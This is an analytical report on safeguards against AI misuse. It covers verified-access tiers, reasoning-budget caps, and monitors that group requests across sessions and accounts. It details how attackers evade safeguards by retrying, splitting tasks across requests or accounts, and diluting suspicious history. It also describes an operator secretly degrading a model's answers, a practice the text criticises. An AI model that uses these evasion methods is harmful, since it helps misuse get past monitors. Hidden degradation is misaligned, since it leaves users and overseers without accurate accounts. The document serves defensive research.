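The tiers mainly change what a model is willing to do, and neither company's programme description offers verified users a larger reasoning budget. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates this with a request to demonstrate a published software flaw. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 declined but could offer safer help, while the version for verified defenders produced a working demonstration. A more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, would also test the flaw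 against a live system. OpenAI said it hadn't designed GPT-5.5-Cyber to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5.

Anthropic warns that users who pass verification may still have permitted work refused or blocked by classifiers. Under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI relaxes its refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not on its Astra models. Both companies offer biology access programmes for approved research organisations, and Anthropic's gives verified life scientists access to its most capable models for internal research.

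Security researchers without an employer can join Anthropic's lowest tier but cannot apply for the higher ones, however skilled they are. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares verification to the identity checks banks carry out before opening an account. Like a bank, Anthropic decides whom to accept. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that AI companies gain a new kind of power because they help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools.

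A reduced reasoning budget could be an intermediate option for people who cannot or do not want to verify their identity, but an anonymous attacker would get the same help as an anonymous researcher.

### Weakening answers without telling the user

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it also restricted help with developing the most advanced language models. Unlike the fallback for cybersecurity and biology, this safeguard was meant to work without notifying the user. Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively.

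Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the relevant passage from the system card, the document in which Anthropic describes the model and its safety tests. The passage lists three methods. Prompt modification changes the instructions the model receives. Steering vectors alter the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes its behaviour by training only a small number of parameters. The passage doesn't mention cutting the reasoning budget.

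Anthropic gave two reasons for the restriction. Recent models could speed up the development of their successors, and the company's terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models. Enforcing that rule through the model itself would keep Claude from helping the developers most willing to break it. These reasons explain the restriction but not why Anthropic wanted to keep it secret.

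Secrecy may improve security, because an attacker who sees a flag knows that the classifier has fired and can change the request and try again. A slightly worse answer would give the attacker less to learn from. Anthropic is concerned about this kind of probing and, in some categories, charges for requests that it blocks before any answer appears. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Yet Anthropic shows its fallback notices in cybersecurity and biology, where it fears the greatest harm from misuse, so it evidently considered a visible safeguard workable there.

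Anthropic estimated that the invisible restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share could be much larger within those organisations. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations and each sent an average amount, the restriction would affect about 30% of their requests. They may well send more than average, which would make the share smaller.

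Several prominent researchers criticized the restriction within hours, Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to losing access to advanced tools for his work without being told. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolies.

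Other critics objected to withholding the help at all. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own research while hindering everyone else's. He expected this to increase Anthropic's power without stopping progress at the frontier. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, warned that the restriction could hold back medical research that depends on AI.

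On 10 June, the day after the release, an Anthropic spokesperson apologised, said that the company had made the wrong trade-off and announced that it would make the safeguard visible. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. Fable 5 now notifies users when it passes a flagged request about frontier model development to an Opus model. This answers the objection to secrecy, but Howard's and Neyshabur's objections still apply because Anthropic continues to withhold the help.

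An undisclosed cut in the reasoning budget would raise the same problem and might be even harder to notice. Operators often hide a model's reasoning, and its length varies from one request to the next. A user who received a poor answer would not know whether the question was hard, the model had made a mistake or the operator had cut the budget. Customers who can see how many reasoning tokens they used might notice a pattern, but people using an ordinary chat app probably wouldn't.

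In cybersecurity, secretly reducing the reasoning budget could also create new risks. If an engineer asked a model to look for flaws in a hospital's software and it found none on the reduced budget, the engineer might wrongly conclude that the software was safe. After a refusal, the engineer would have used another tool. In such a case, the earlier assumption that a reduced answer harms an innocent user much less than a refusal would be badly wrong.

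Secrecy would also make false alarms harder to correct. Anthropic and OpenAI both ask users to report wrongly flagged requests, and Anthropic uses the reports to narrow its safeguards. A user who never learns of a reduction can't report it, or apply for verified access to avoid the next one. With hundreds of innocent people flagged for every attacker, the operator would lose a lot of information about its mistakes to hide the restriction from very few people.

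Attackers may be the most likely to notice a reduced reasoning budget, because they can run an exploit and see that it fails, or compare the answer with another model's. An engineer who receives a plausible but incomplete review has less reason to check. An operator that cuts a reasoning budget should therefore tell the user about the cut and warn that the answer may be incomplete, but it need not reveal which words triggered the classifier.

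## Repeated attempts and split tasks under a per-request cap

A per-request cap limits the reasoning behind each answer but not the total across answers, because the user decides how many requests to send. An attacker can repeat the task until an attempt succeeds, or divide it into parts that each fit under the cap. This is the main objection to per-request caps as a safeguard. How serious it is depends on how well many short answers can replace one long one.

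Agents can get around a per-request cap without anyone planning it, because their programs routinely call the model many times. McFadyen and colleagues capped each call, but scores on several of their tests kept rising with total computation across calls. A much tighter cap might have held the scores down. A cap on each call doesn't limit an agent's total computation unless the operator also limits the number of calls. Applying the cap to a whole run closes that gap, but the user can then start another run.

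### Trying again

In the hypothetical example used earlier, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Suppose the operator caps each run at 2 million. If every attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each capped attempt has a 5% chance of success (*p*), seven attempts have about a 30% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁷). They use at most 14 million tokens, while the single long run with the same chance of success may use 50 million. Twenty-five capped attempts would also use 50 million tokens, but would have a 72% chance of at least one success.

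A tighter cap forces the attacker to make more attempts. If it lowers the chance of success per attempt from 5% to 1%, the attacker needs 36 attempts instead of seven for a 30% chance of succeeding at least once. When the chances are small, a cap that makes success five times less likely means about five times as many attempts. That is not much of an obstacle when software sends them, and neither is the price. In AISI's cyber tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average.

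Irregular, AISI's partner in these tests, has proposed a measure called cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On difficult cyber tasks, AISI and Irregular found that this cost first falls as the budget per run grows and then rises again. Very short runs rarely succeed, and very long ones often continue after the model has made a fatal mistake. An attacker who can start again would choose the cheapest length in between even without a cap, so a cap above that length doesn't raise the attacker's cost per success.

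In the hypothetical example, capped attempts use at most 2 million ÷ 0.05, or 40 million, tokens per success. With the straight-line curve from the earlier example, uncapped runs use about 130 million tokens per success, even if each run stops as soon as it succeeds.

### Attempts that fail for the same reason

This arithmetic overstates the attacker's chances if the attempts are not independent. A 5% success rate is usually an average over many tasks, and the chance of success can vary widely from one task to another.

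| What lies behind the 5% average | 1 attempt | 7 attempts | 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 5% chance | 5% | 30% | 72% |
| Half the tasks have a 10% chance, the rest none | 5% | 26% | 46% |
| A tenth of the tasks have a 50% chance, the rest none | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| A twentieth of the tasks always succeed, the rest never | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the bottom row, repeated attempts don't help, because the model either has the skill a task requires or lacks it. An operator who knows only the average can't tell which row applies. To find out, testers have to run the capped model many times on each task and see whether the successes are spread across the tasks or concentrated in a few.

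Real tasks seem to lie between the extremes. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the model Qwen3.8-27B 12 long tasks, including formal proofs, fast code for graphics chips and a web browser exploit. About 100 agents worked separately on each task for 12 hours, and an automatic scorer picked the best result. The first 20 agents produced 60% to 94% of the full group's improvement.

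Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple model. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, then:

expected best score of *N* attempts = *μ* + *a* × *σ*

The factor *a* grows very slowly with *N*, from about 1.5 for ten attempts to 2.5 for a hundred. On the browser task, which is scored from 0 to 16, a single agent averaged 3.75 with a standard deviation of 0.75. Under the formula, the best of 100 agents would score about 5.6, a gain of less than two points for a hundred times the computation. Repetition can therefore reach goals only slightly beyond a typical attempt.

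Repetition also adds little when a model performs about the same every time. Wang and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some of the same tasks and found that its scores were high and varied little between runs, so extra runs hardly improved its best result. If other leading models behave this way on dangerous tasks, repeated attempts will help attackers less than the 5% example suggests.

How much repeated attempts help also depends on the type of task. McFadyen and colleagues took a fixed total budget and compared one long attempt with several shorter ones. Shorter attempts helped most on medical and expert questions, where the model only has to give an answer. They helped least where the model works in an environment that keeps its changes, such as a computer it is configuring, because starting over throws away useful work. Breaking into a network resembles the second kind of task,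 although McFadyen and colleagues used their cyber data only for capability curves, not for this comparison.

### Tasks that need a minimum length

Some tasks can't be completed under a cap, however many times a model tries. AISI's simulated network attack may be one of them, since no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies a mathematical problem in which this kind of minimum is easy to see.

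In its simplest form, the problem consists of two separate paths, each a long chain of points. The model receives a shuffled list of the links and must identify which of two endpoints lies on the same path as a given starting point. Mirtaheri and colleagues analysed an idealised solver that can look up the neighbours of only one point at a time. If a path has *L* links and the solver makes no more than (*L* − 2) ÷ 2 lookups, it is right exactly half the time. Those lookups provide no information about the answer, so a majority vote over a thousand such attempts is still right only half the time.

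A harder version adds junctions where the solver can take a wrong turn. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small models to write out only the shortest route. These models behaved as if they were guessing at each junction, and their chance of finding the route was close to:

chance per attempt = 1 ÷ (3 × 4^(*d* − 1))

Here *d* is the depth of the network. The chance is one in three at depth 1 and one in 768 at depth 5. A user would need about 1,770 attempts at depth 5 for a 90% chance of finding a correct route, and each additional level would quadruple that number. A model trained to write out a longer search, including its wrong turns, solved the problem in a single attempt.

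Three larger open models, each with 32 billion parameters, showed a similar threshold. They needed roughly a thousand tokens of reasoning to do noticeably better than guessing, and extra attempts helped only beyond that point. Mirtaheri and colleagues limit their conclusions to this family of problems, and nobody has shown that dangerous tasks have the same structure.

Other results from 2025 seem to conflict on whether long reasoning or repetition is better above the minimum. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, compared the two on mathematics problems with a budget of 16,000 tokens. Taking the most common of several short answers was up to about 22% more accurate than one long chain of reasoning. But Aggarwal and Welleck found that, at equal numbers of tokens, several attempts were almost always worse than longer reasoning, though voting on their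 answers could still improve accuracy by more than 10%.

The disagreement probably comes from how each team made the reasoning longer. Ghosal and colleagues used budget forcing to keep the model from stopping. On grade-school problems, their smallest model normally reasoned for 385 tokens. Extending this to about 16,000 lowered its accuracy by 11.8%, while using the same number of tokens for separate attempts raised it by 10.1%. Aggarwal and Welleck trained their model to use the length it was given. Repeated attempts therefore work better than reasoning extended past the point where it helps, but they substitute less well for reasoning the model can use. Both teams tested small models on mathematics, so the results are only a rough guide to what a large model would do in a cyberattack.

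A cap may also remove mainly the attempts that would have failed. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares many answers to the same mathematics question. The answer with the shortest reasoning was more accurate than a randomly chosen one, by an average of 2.2% to 15.7% depending on the model. The longest answers were considerably less accurate than random ones. One likely reason is that a model keeps writing when it isn't making progress towards an answer. If an operator sets the cap so that only the longest attempts exceed it, most of the successful ones will still fit.

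A per-request cap resists repeated attempts only if it is below the reasoning length that the dangerous task needs. An operator can check this by giving the capped model many attempts at the task, since a single attempt may fail by chance.

### Recognising a success

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, seven independent attempts have about a 30% chance of producing at least one success. The user benefits from that higher chance only if they can tell which attempt succeeded. If they pick one of the seven at random, their chance of picking a successful one is still 5%.

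Models themselves are often poor at picking the right answer from several attempts. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested ten models on search, coding, reasoning and tool use. More attempts raised the chance that at least one was right, but the models frequently failed to choose it. Li and colleagues call this shortfall the verification gap. Majority voting does not solve the problem at low success rates, because an answer that appears in one attempt out of twenty will rarely be the most common.

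A user with several attempts at a piece of code can usually find out which ones work by running them. Someone with seven laboratory protocols, at most one of which works, might have to carry out each slow experiment in turn. Repetition is therefore a more serious objection to per-request caps in cybersecurity than in biology. The advantage in biology is small, though, because caps withhold less there to begin with.

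Feedback also makes each further attempt more productive. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests on Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers raised models' scores by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 points without it. These figures count any correct submission, even one the model later abandoned. In a small pilot, a second model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some tests, so the verification gap may shrink as models become better judges.

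### Dividing the task

Splitting a task carries results from one attempt to the next, whereas repetition starts from nothing each time. Splitting can therefore solve tasks that no single capped attempt could finish. In the two-path problem, an attempt that stops halfway is useless as an answer. But if it outputs the label of the last point it reached, the next attempt can continue from that label alone, without the long chain of reasoning that led to it.

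By the same reasoning, AISI's 30-million-token minimum offers less protection than it seemed to. It applies to a single run, so several shorter runs might still succeed if each passed its findings to the next.

Splitting should work when the parts are separable and pass only short results between them, and the user can plan the division and combine the results. Adding up a long column of numbers meets these conditions, since each block produces one subtotal. Splitting should fail when each step depends on a long earlier chain that nobody can summarise without losing something important, or when the user can't plan the division. Someone who can divide a difficult task correctly often understands much of it already, so a per-request cap probably hinders novices more than experts. The experts' advantage shrinks if a model can make the plan within its cap.

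The cost of a split task is:

total cost = sum of the parts + planning + transfer + error correction

Transfer is the amount spent telling the model, in each new request, what it needs to know from the other requests. Error correction is the amount spent finding and redoing parts that went wrong. The formula applies to tokens, money or a person's time.

An invented example shows how splitting a task takes more tokens as the cap tightens. The task needs 40,000 tokens of work and another 5,000 for planning. Each request uses 2,000 tokens of its cap on transfer, and each part is correct 95% of the time. A user who can check every part redoes only the faulty ones, while a user who can check only the finished result has to redo every part if it is wrong.

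| Cap per request | Parts | Total tokens if the user can check each part | Total tokens if the user can check only the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 58,000 | 70,000 |
| 4,000 | 20 | 89,000 | 228,000 |
| 3,000 | 40 | 131,000 | 939,000 |
| 2,000 | impossible | – | – |

At a cap of 10,000 tokens, a user who splits the task and can check each part uses about 45% more tokens than a single uncapped request. At 3,000, that user needs about three times as many tokens as the uncapped request, and a user who can check only the result needs more than 20 times as many. At 2,000, transfer fills the whole request and leaves no room for work. The table probably overstates the penalty for small parts, because a model should make fewer mistakes on them. Many legitimate requests would also need more than 3,000 tokens.

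Even 939,000 tokens cost little money. The more important obstacles for an attacker are the time and skill needed for planning and checking, and the longer trail of requests that an operator could connect.

Experiments with teams of agents suggest that coordination has drawbacks but can still improve results overall. Wang and colleagues also arranged their agents in leaderless teams of ten that shared notes. On eight of the 12 tasks, an average team scored higher than the best of ten agents working alone. Across all 12 tasks, the best of ten teams beat the best of 100 separate agents by an average of 27%. On the task of formalising a mathematical proof, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best separate agent scored 19.0. Estimates that assume repeated attempts are completely isolated may therefore understate what the same number of attempts can achieve when agents share what they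 find.

Teams in which one agent assigned work to the others did worse than teams without a leader. Single teams of 100 agents also scored lower than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried them. Each agent worked for hours, so the experiment does not show how well agents under a tight cap would cooperate.

### Evidence from split misuse

Attackers already split tasks to get around safeguards that judge one request at a time. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found that people can produce harmful results by combining models that are each safe on their own (*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, 2024). Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues found that misuse spread over many harmless-looking requests gives attackers substantial help and is hard to detect from any one request (*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, 2025). In November 2025, Anthropic described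 a real espionage campaign whose operators had split their work into tasks that looked innocent to Anthropic's model.

None of this work tested a cap on reasoning. The attackers were avoiding refusals and detection, which only requires each part of a task to look harmless. To get under a cap, each part must also need little reasoning. This work is therefore only indirect evidence about caps, and how far it applies depends on which requests the operator caps.

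If the operator caps only requests that a classifier flags, the evidence applies almost directly, because parts that look harmless don't trigger the classifier and the model works on them with its full budget. The evidence applies less directly to a cap on everyone's requests. Attackers need a strong model most for the hardest parts of a task, and those parts are the most likely to exceed the cap, however innocent they look. Researchers could repeat these experiments under several different caps to measure whether attackers could divide those parts further without losing too much, recording both how often the reassembled result works and how many requests it takes.

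## Counting use across requests and accounts

An attacker can stay under a per-request cap by repeating or splitting a task, but an operator can count the tokens used across a whole task, an account or a verified customer and cap the total. The operator can also assess related requests together and restrict the user as the combined risk grows. Both methods depend on knowing which requests belong together. If an attacker can keep opening accounts that the operator can't connect, neither method gives much protection unless the operator also restricts many ordinary users.

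### Counting tokens

Operators' existing quotas mostly limit use per minute or per day. According to Ansari, Anthropic's lowest tier allows 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute, and its highest allows up to 10 million input tokens a minute. No model in AISI's tests completed the simulated network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. If nearly all of those were input, a customer could use that many in about 17 hours on the lowest tier and three minutes on the highest. The operator would need a cap on cumulative use to prevent that.

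An operator can enforce a plain cumulative cap without reading what customers write. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for companies that rent out computing power. Each company would add up a customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A model's operator could do the same with tokens.

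Many customers have good reasons to use a lot of tokens. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) doubts that even misuse requiring a lot of inference compute would stand out from other heavy use. Instead of capping all tokens, an operator could cap only those spent on a risky subject, such as cybersecurity. The ledger below compares the two caps, using invented totals for one month.

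| Customer | All tokens | Tokens classed as cybersecurity | Cap of 20 million on everything | Cap of 5 million on cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation company | 60 million | 0 | Stopped | Unaffected |
| Software company | 300 million | 2 million | Stopped | Unaffected |
| Authorised penetration tester | 45 million | 40 million | Stopped | Stopped |
| Intruder with one account | 35 million | 32 million | Stopped | Stopped |
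| Intruder whose requests mostly look like ordinary programming | 35 million | 3 million | Stopped | Unaffected |
| Intruder with ten accounts | 3.5 million each | 3.2 million each | Unaffected | Unaffected |

The plain cap stops both intruders who use a single account, but it also stops the translators and the software company. If the operator raised it to 300 million to accommodate the software company, it would no longer stop any of the intruders. The cybersecurity cap does not restrict either company, and the operator could give the penetration tester a higher one through verified access. But it works only if a classifier recognises the subject of each request, and people who split a task try to make the parts look ordinary. Neither cap affects the intruder with ten accounts unless the operator can tell that one person controls them all.

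### Judging requests together

A token total doesn't measure what a user could do with the answers. Stateful monitoring tries to assess this by judging a request together with earlier requests believed to come from the same user. The operator groups the requests, estimates what the user could achieve with all the answers combined, and adjusts its response as the estimate rises.

Suppose a harmful task has five necessary parts. A user who has obtained one probably has an innocent purpose and keeps the full budget. Once the user has three, the operator might cut the remaining allowance from 20 million tokens to 5 million. Once the user has four, the operator might ask a person to review the account, and it would block a request for the fifth.

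Waiting for the fifth request before acting would be risky. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that an agent working through a split task typically does some harm, such as obtaining passwords, several requests before it finishes. A reduced budget suits this early stage, when the evidence is too weak to justify a block. However, researchers have so far tested monitors that allow or refuse requests. Their results show how well an operator can recognise split misuse, but not how well a smaller budget would contain it.

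### When the operator knows who sent each request

Use is easiest to count when all of a user's requests can be traced to one account. In their 2025 study of misuse split across requests, Brown and colleagues first tried a detector that judged each request alone. They measured its AUC, the chance that it scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The detector reached 0.60 on parts of split tasks, and 0.76 after training on examples of the same kind of attack.

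Brown and colleagues then let the detector look at each user's recent history. This worked when about half the requests were harmful, but a user could defeat it by adding enough harmless requests to push the harmful ones out of that history. So they kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, however old, and had a model judge them together. With a large Llama model as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With the smaller trained detector, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

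Even with an AUC of 0.86, the monitor ranks a harmless case above a harmful one in about one of every seven such pairs, and mixing harmful requests with harmless ones still caused many more false alarms. The simulated users each sent between 10 and 400 requests, and the test assumed that the operator could trace every request to the right person.

### Finding related requests across accounts

Attackers who use several accounts are harder to trace. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that groups requests by content instead of by account. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and adds it to the nearest cluster of earlier requests. If no cluster is near enough, it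 starts a new one.

Each cluster stores its most suspicious requests, whichever accounts they came from. When the requests' total score passes a set threshold, a language model reads them together and decides whether to refuse the latest request. Most requests never reach this stage, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

Brown and colleagues hid cyberattacks spread over several accounts among harmless conversations and compared their monitor with one that judged each conversation separately.

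| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Separate | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Separate | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Clustering helped at both ratios, but at 100 to 1 the monitor missed a third of the attacks. It also refused about 400 harmless conversations in a stream of 27,200, and attackers are probably much rarer on a real service. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests, so some attackers may have got most of what they wanted before the refusal.

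The researchers also had six people attack the monitor for two months with full knowledge of how it worked. It caught ordinary jailbreaks too, because people looking for a working prompt tried variants from several accounts. It did worse when the parts of an attack used different vocabulary and fell into different clusters. The team then made the monitor check several neighbouring clusters, but concluded that a determined attacker could still hide some of the evidence.

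Requests from the same project often have little content in common. Someone building a robot might ask about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration in three separate conversations. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to give similar embeddings to requests that serve the same goal, even if their subjects differ. For each new request, their system retrieves the closest earlier ones from any session, and a second model judges whether the requests together point to a harmful goal.

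A Llama model with 8 billion parameters recognised 49.5% of the harmful cases when given one earlier request and 76.5% when given five. It did only slightly better, at 77.5%, when the researchers gave it five requests that certainly belonged to the same task. When it classified a case as harmful, it was right 91% of the time. That accuracy wouldn't carry over to a real service, because every request in the test came from a harmful or harmless task that had been split up, and most real requests don't.

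Liao and colleagues also hid the test requests among 50,000 real chatbot requests. The closest match came from the same task 95.7% of the time. When they added requests that looked similar but had different goals, the rate fell to 77.2%. Harmful requests were harder to match than harmless ones. With look-alikes and competing tasks present, the retrieval models they compared found the right match for only 51% to 62% of harmful requests. A large volume of unrelated traffic therefore hinders matching less than a small number of innocent users who ask for nearly the same thing.

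### The limit for unconnected identities

Suppose three new accounts each request a different piece of ordinary code. They may belong to three engineers, or to one attacker who will combine the pieces on another computer. The operator receives the same requests either way. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) proves how much this limits any defence.

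Their proof gives the defender every advantage except one. The defender has the full history of requests, every link between accounts that the service can establish, unlimited computing power, and exact knowledge of what each request contributes to a harmful task. It doesn't know who will combine the answers. The main theorem makes these assumptions:

- The attacker needs every part of the task and has no other way to get them.
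- The attacker sends one request for each part and doesn't retry.
- At least one ordinary user asks for each part, and nothing the defender can observe makes any of the requests for a part more likely than the others to be the attacker's.
- Each request counts towards only one part of one task.

The best that any defender can do is then:

lowest possible attack success rate = max(0, 1 − *B* ÷ *D*)

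*B* is the average number of ordinary requests that the defender blocks. *D* is the sum, over all tasks, of the number of ordinary users who ask for the part of the task that the fewest of them request. The success rate is for the task the defender protects least well.

Suppose an attacker's task has three parts, which 40, 12 and 25 ordinary users also request. The defender needs to block only one part, so it chooses the one with 12 ordinary requests, and *D* is 12. It can't tell which of the 13 requests for that part is the attacker's. Blocking all 13 stops the attack but also turns away 12 ordinary users. Tossing a coin to decide whether to block all 13 turns away six ordinary users on average and lets the attack succeed half the time.

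Sun and colleagues tested this on 91 synthetic programming tasks with 11,393 ordinary requests for the same parts. *D* was 1,998, so stopping every attack meant blocking 17.54% of the ordinary requests. By the formula, a service that blocked only 1% of them could prevent about 6% of attacks.

Far fewer ordinary requests were blocked when ordinary users came back through accounts that the service recognised. The defender could then block the first request from any new account for one part of each task, and let known accounts through. This stopped every attack while blocking about 0.80% of ordinary requests. Good grouping therefore helped about as much as a twentyfold reduction in false alarms.

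This advantage shrinks if users can try again after a block. When everyone may make up to *R* attempts, the formula becomes:

lowest possible attack success rate = max(0, 1 − *β* ÷ (*d* × (*R* − (*R* − 1) × *β*)))

Here *β* is the share of ordinary requests that the defender blocks, counting retries, and *d* is *D* as a share of ordinary requests. In the favourable case, *d* is about 0.8%. If the service blocks 1% of ordinary requests, no attack succeeds on the first attempt, but 37% succeed within two attempts and 92% within sixteen. The increase depends partly on how one measures the burden on ordinary users. If one counts only those who never get an answer, the formula gives the same trade-off however many retries the service allows.

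Retries also let an attacker learn which kinds of request get through, while the service gets no feedback on whether a block was justified. In simulations, attackers who learned this way succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for attackers who never changed their approach.

Real monitors did worse than the ideal defender. Sun and colleagues tested ten policies, including no defence and a version of Brown and colleagues' clustering monitor. They required each to block no more than 1% of the ordinary requests for the same parts and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. On kinds of task the monitors hadn't encountered, every policy that met both limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt.

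One of the ten was *TwinGate* (2026), a retrieval system for traffic that an operator can't trace to individual users. Its paper shares two authors with the August paper. TwinGate had beaten three other defences in its own evaluation, but in the later tests, the settings that kept within the first limit blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated traffic. By contrast, a defender that knew who would combine the answers stopped every attack without wrongly blocking anything.

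The theorem is about blocking, but the same argument applies to reducing the reasoning budget. If an operator can't tell an attacker's request from an engineer's, it can't reduce the attacker's budget without also reducing the engineer's.

Grouping by content can still be useful, and it affects few other users if a harmful task has a necessary part that hardly anyone else wants. When Sun and colleagues included only one ordinary request for each of the attacker's, one monitor that met both limits kept attack success to 40% on the first attempt, although it rose to 84% by the fifth. They constructed the traffic themselves, so their results don't show how often real attackers use accounts that a service can't connect. Their model also lets the attacker create new identities freely, which an operator may be able to make harder.

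### Making identities harder to multiply

With a cumulative cap on each identity, an attacker needs at least this many identities:

identities needed = tokens the task requires ÷ cap per identity

A task that requires 30 million tokens needs at least six identities under a cap of 5 million, and more if passing results between them uses extra tokens. If a new account costs the attacker $1, the cap adds $6 to the cost of the attack. If a false identity that can pass the operator's checks costs $500, the cap adds $3,000, and the attacker risks discovery six times. These prices are invented, but they show that the effectiveness of a cumulative cap depends as much on the cost of an identity as on the number of tokens allowed.

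Sun and colleagues suggest payment records, reputation and privacy-preserving credentials as ways to link requests or make new identities harder to create, but they didn't test any of them. A privacy-preserving credential might prove that its holder is a distinct, approved person without revealing who they are. Payment records are the easiest to use because operators already have them, and several accounts that pay with one card probably belong together. However, an attacker can use several cards, and coworkers who share a company card may have no other connection.

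Checking identity documents links an account to a person more reliably. Anthropic already collects documents and biometric data in some circumstances, though Ansari notes that providers generally authenticate accounts without the full checks that banks do. Thousands of people may also use a model through one business account. The developer then has only one total for all of them, unless the business passes on a stable identifier for each user.

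Reliably linking requests and accounts to the same user reduces that user's privacy. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* reports an objection that identity checks by cloud providers would conflict with privacy rules. Monitors that compare requests also have to store what people wrote. Liao and colleagues warn that their method would require an operator to store and search sensitive conversations, and might block innocent users by combining their unrelated past requests.

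An operator can only connect requests while it still has records of them. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers can arrange for it to keep none. Google keeps them for 90 days, or 60 for some of the most capable models. An attacker who spread a task over four months could outlast all of these periods. An operator could keep token totals for longer, since they reveal much less than the text, but it couldn't judge requests together from totals alone.

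Identity checks also exclude people who can't or won't verify themselves. An operator could let them use the model under a small cumulative reasoning cap, but the cap would have to be low enough that an attacker couldn't get enough reasoning for a dangerous task by combining a handful of unverified accounts.

### When the work is spread over several companies

Even perfect identity checks at one company don't reveal what a customer does at another. If six companies each allowed 5 million tokens of cybersecurity work, one person could get 30 million under their real name without exceeding any company's cap. The companies could prevent this by sharing their totals.

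*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) considers a similar problem for cloud providers that might have to limit the computing power they supply to certain customers. It suggests that the providers would probably need a shared platform, because a customer could otherwise divide the work among them. It measures each customer's use in arithmetic operations:

operations = peak operations per second × share of peak used × seconds × number of chips

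Eight chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for an hour, perform about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. Counting operations gives companies a common unit of computation across models, but it doesn't measure capability. Under the scheme, providers report only twice a year, which is far too slow to interrupt an attack that takes hours or days.

To add up one person's use, companies would need a way to recognise that person in each other's records. They would have to give competitors information about their customers, and an innocent user flagged by mistake on one service could then be flagged on others. Nearly every company with a strong enough model would also have to take part. If only five of the six companies shared totals, the person could still obtain 10 million tokens.

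Dividing work between companies makes an attack harder, since the attacker has to move results between models and pass each company's checks. But an open-weight model on the attacker's own hardware has no cap, so the attacker can use it to plan the task and do the easier parts, and save the capped services for the parts that need a stronger model.

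## Whether a release decision can rest on a cap

Suppose an operator tests a new model on attacks against company networks. The model succeeds with 50 million tokens and fails with 10 million, so the operator wants to release it with a cap of 10 million. The cap can justify the release only if the operator has tested everything a customer can do under the cap, left a margin for better tools and confirmed that nobody can raise the cap. The operator also has to repeat the tests whenever the model or the setting changes. OpenAI's practice falls somewhat short of this, because when it sells a version of a model that uses more compute, it relies mainly on tests of the standard version and tests the higher-compute version separately only where it expects the difference to matter.

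### Testing everything a customer can reach

Customers can often use far more compute than the cap on a single answer. Caparelli Piochi (2026), in *The Inference Gap*, notes that a single agent task can involve hundreds of model calls, each with its own long reasoning. If a task uses 300 calls, an operator that tests only single answers has tested with one three-hundredth of the compute a customer can use. The operator also needs to test whole agent runs, parallel attempts and any product that combines several attempts into one answer.

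OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model's performance was still improving at the largest budgets AISI gave it. If customers can always pay for more tokens, there is no highest budget to test. An enforced cap on each account's total tokens gives the operator a highest budget to test, which is probably the best reason to include a cap in a release decision.

The operator also needs enough runs. If the model fails in all of *n* independent attempts, the highest success rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

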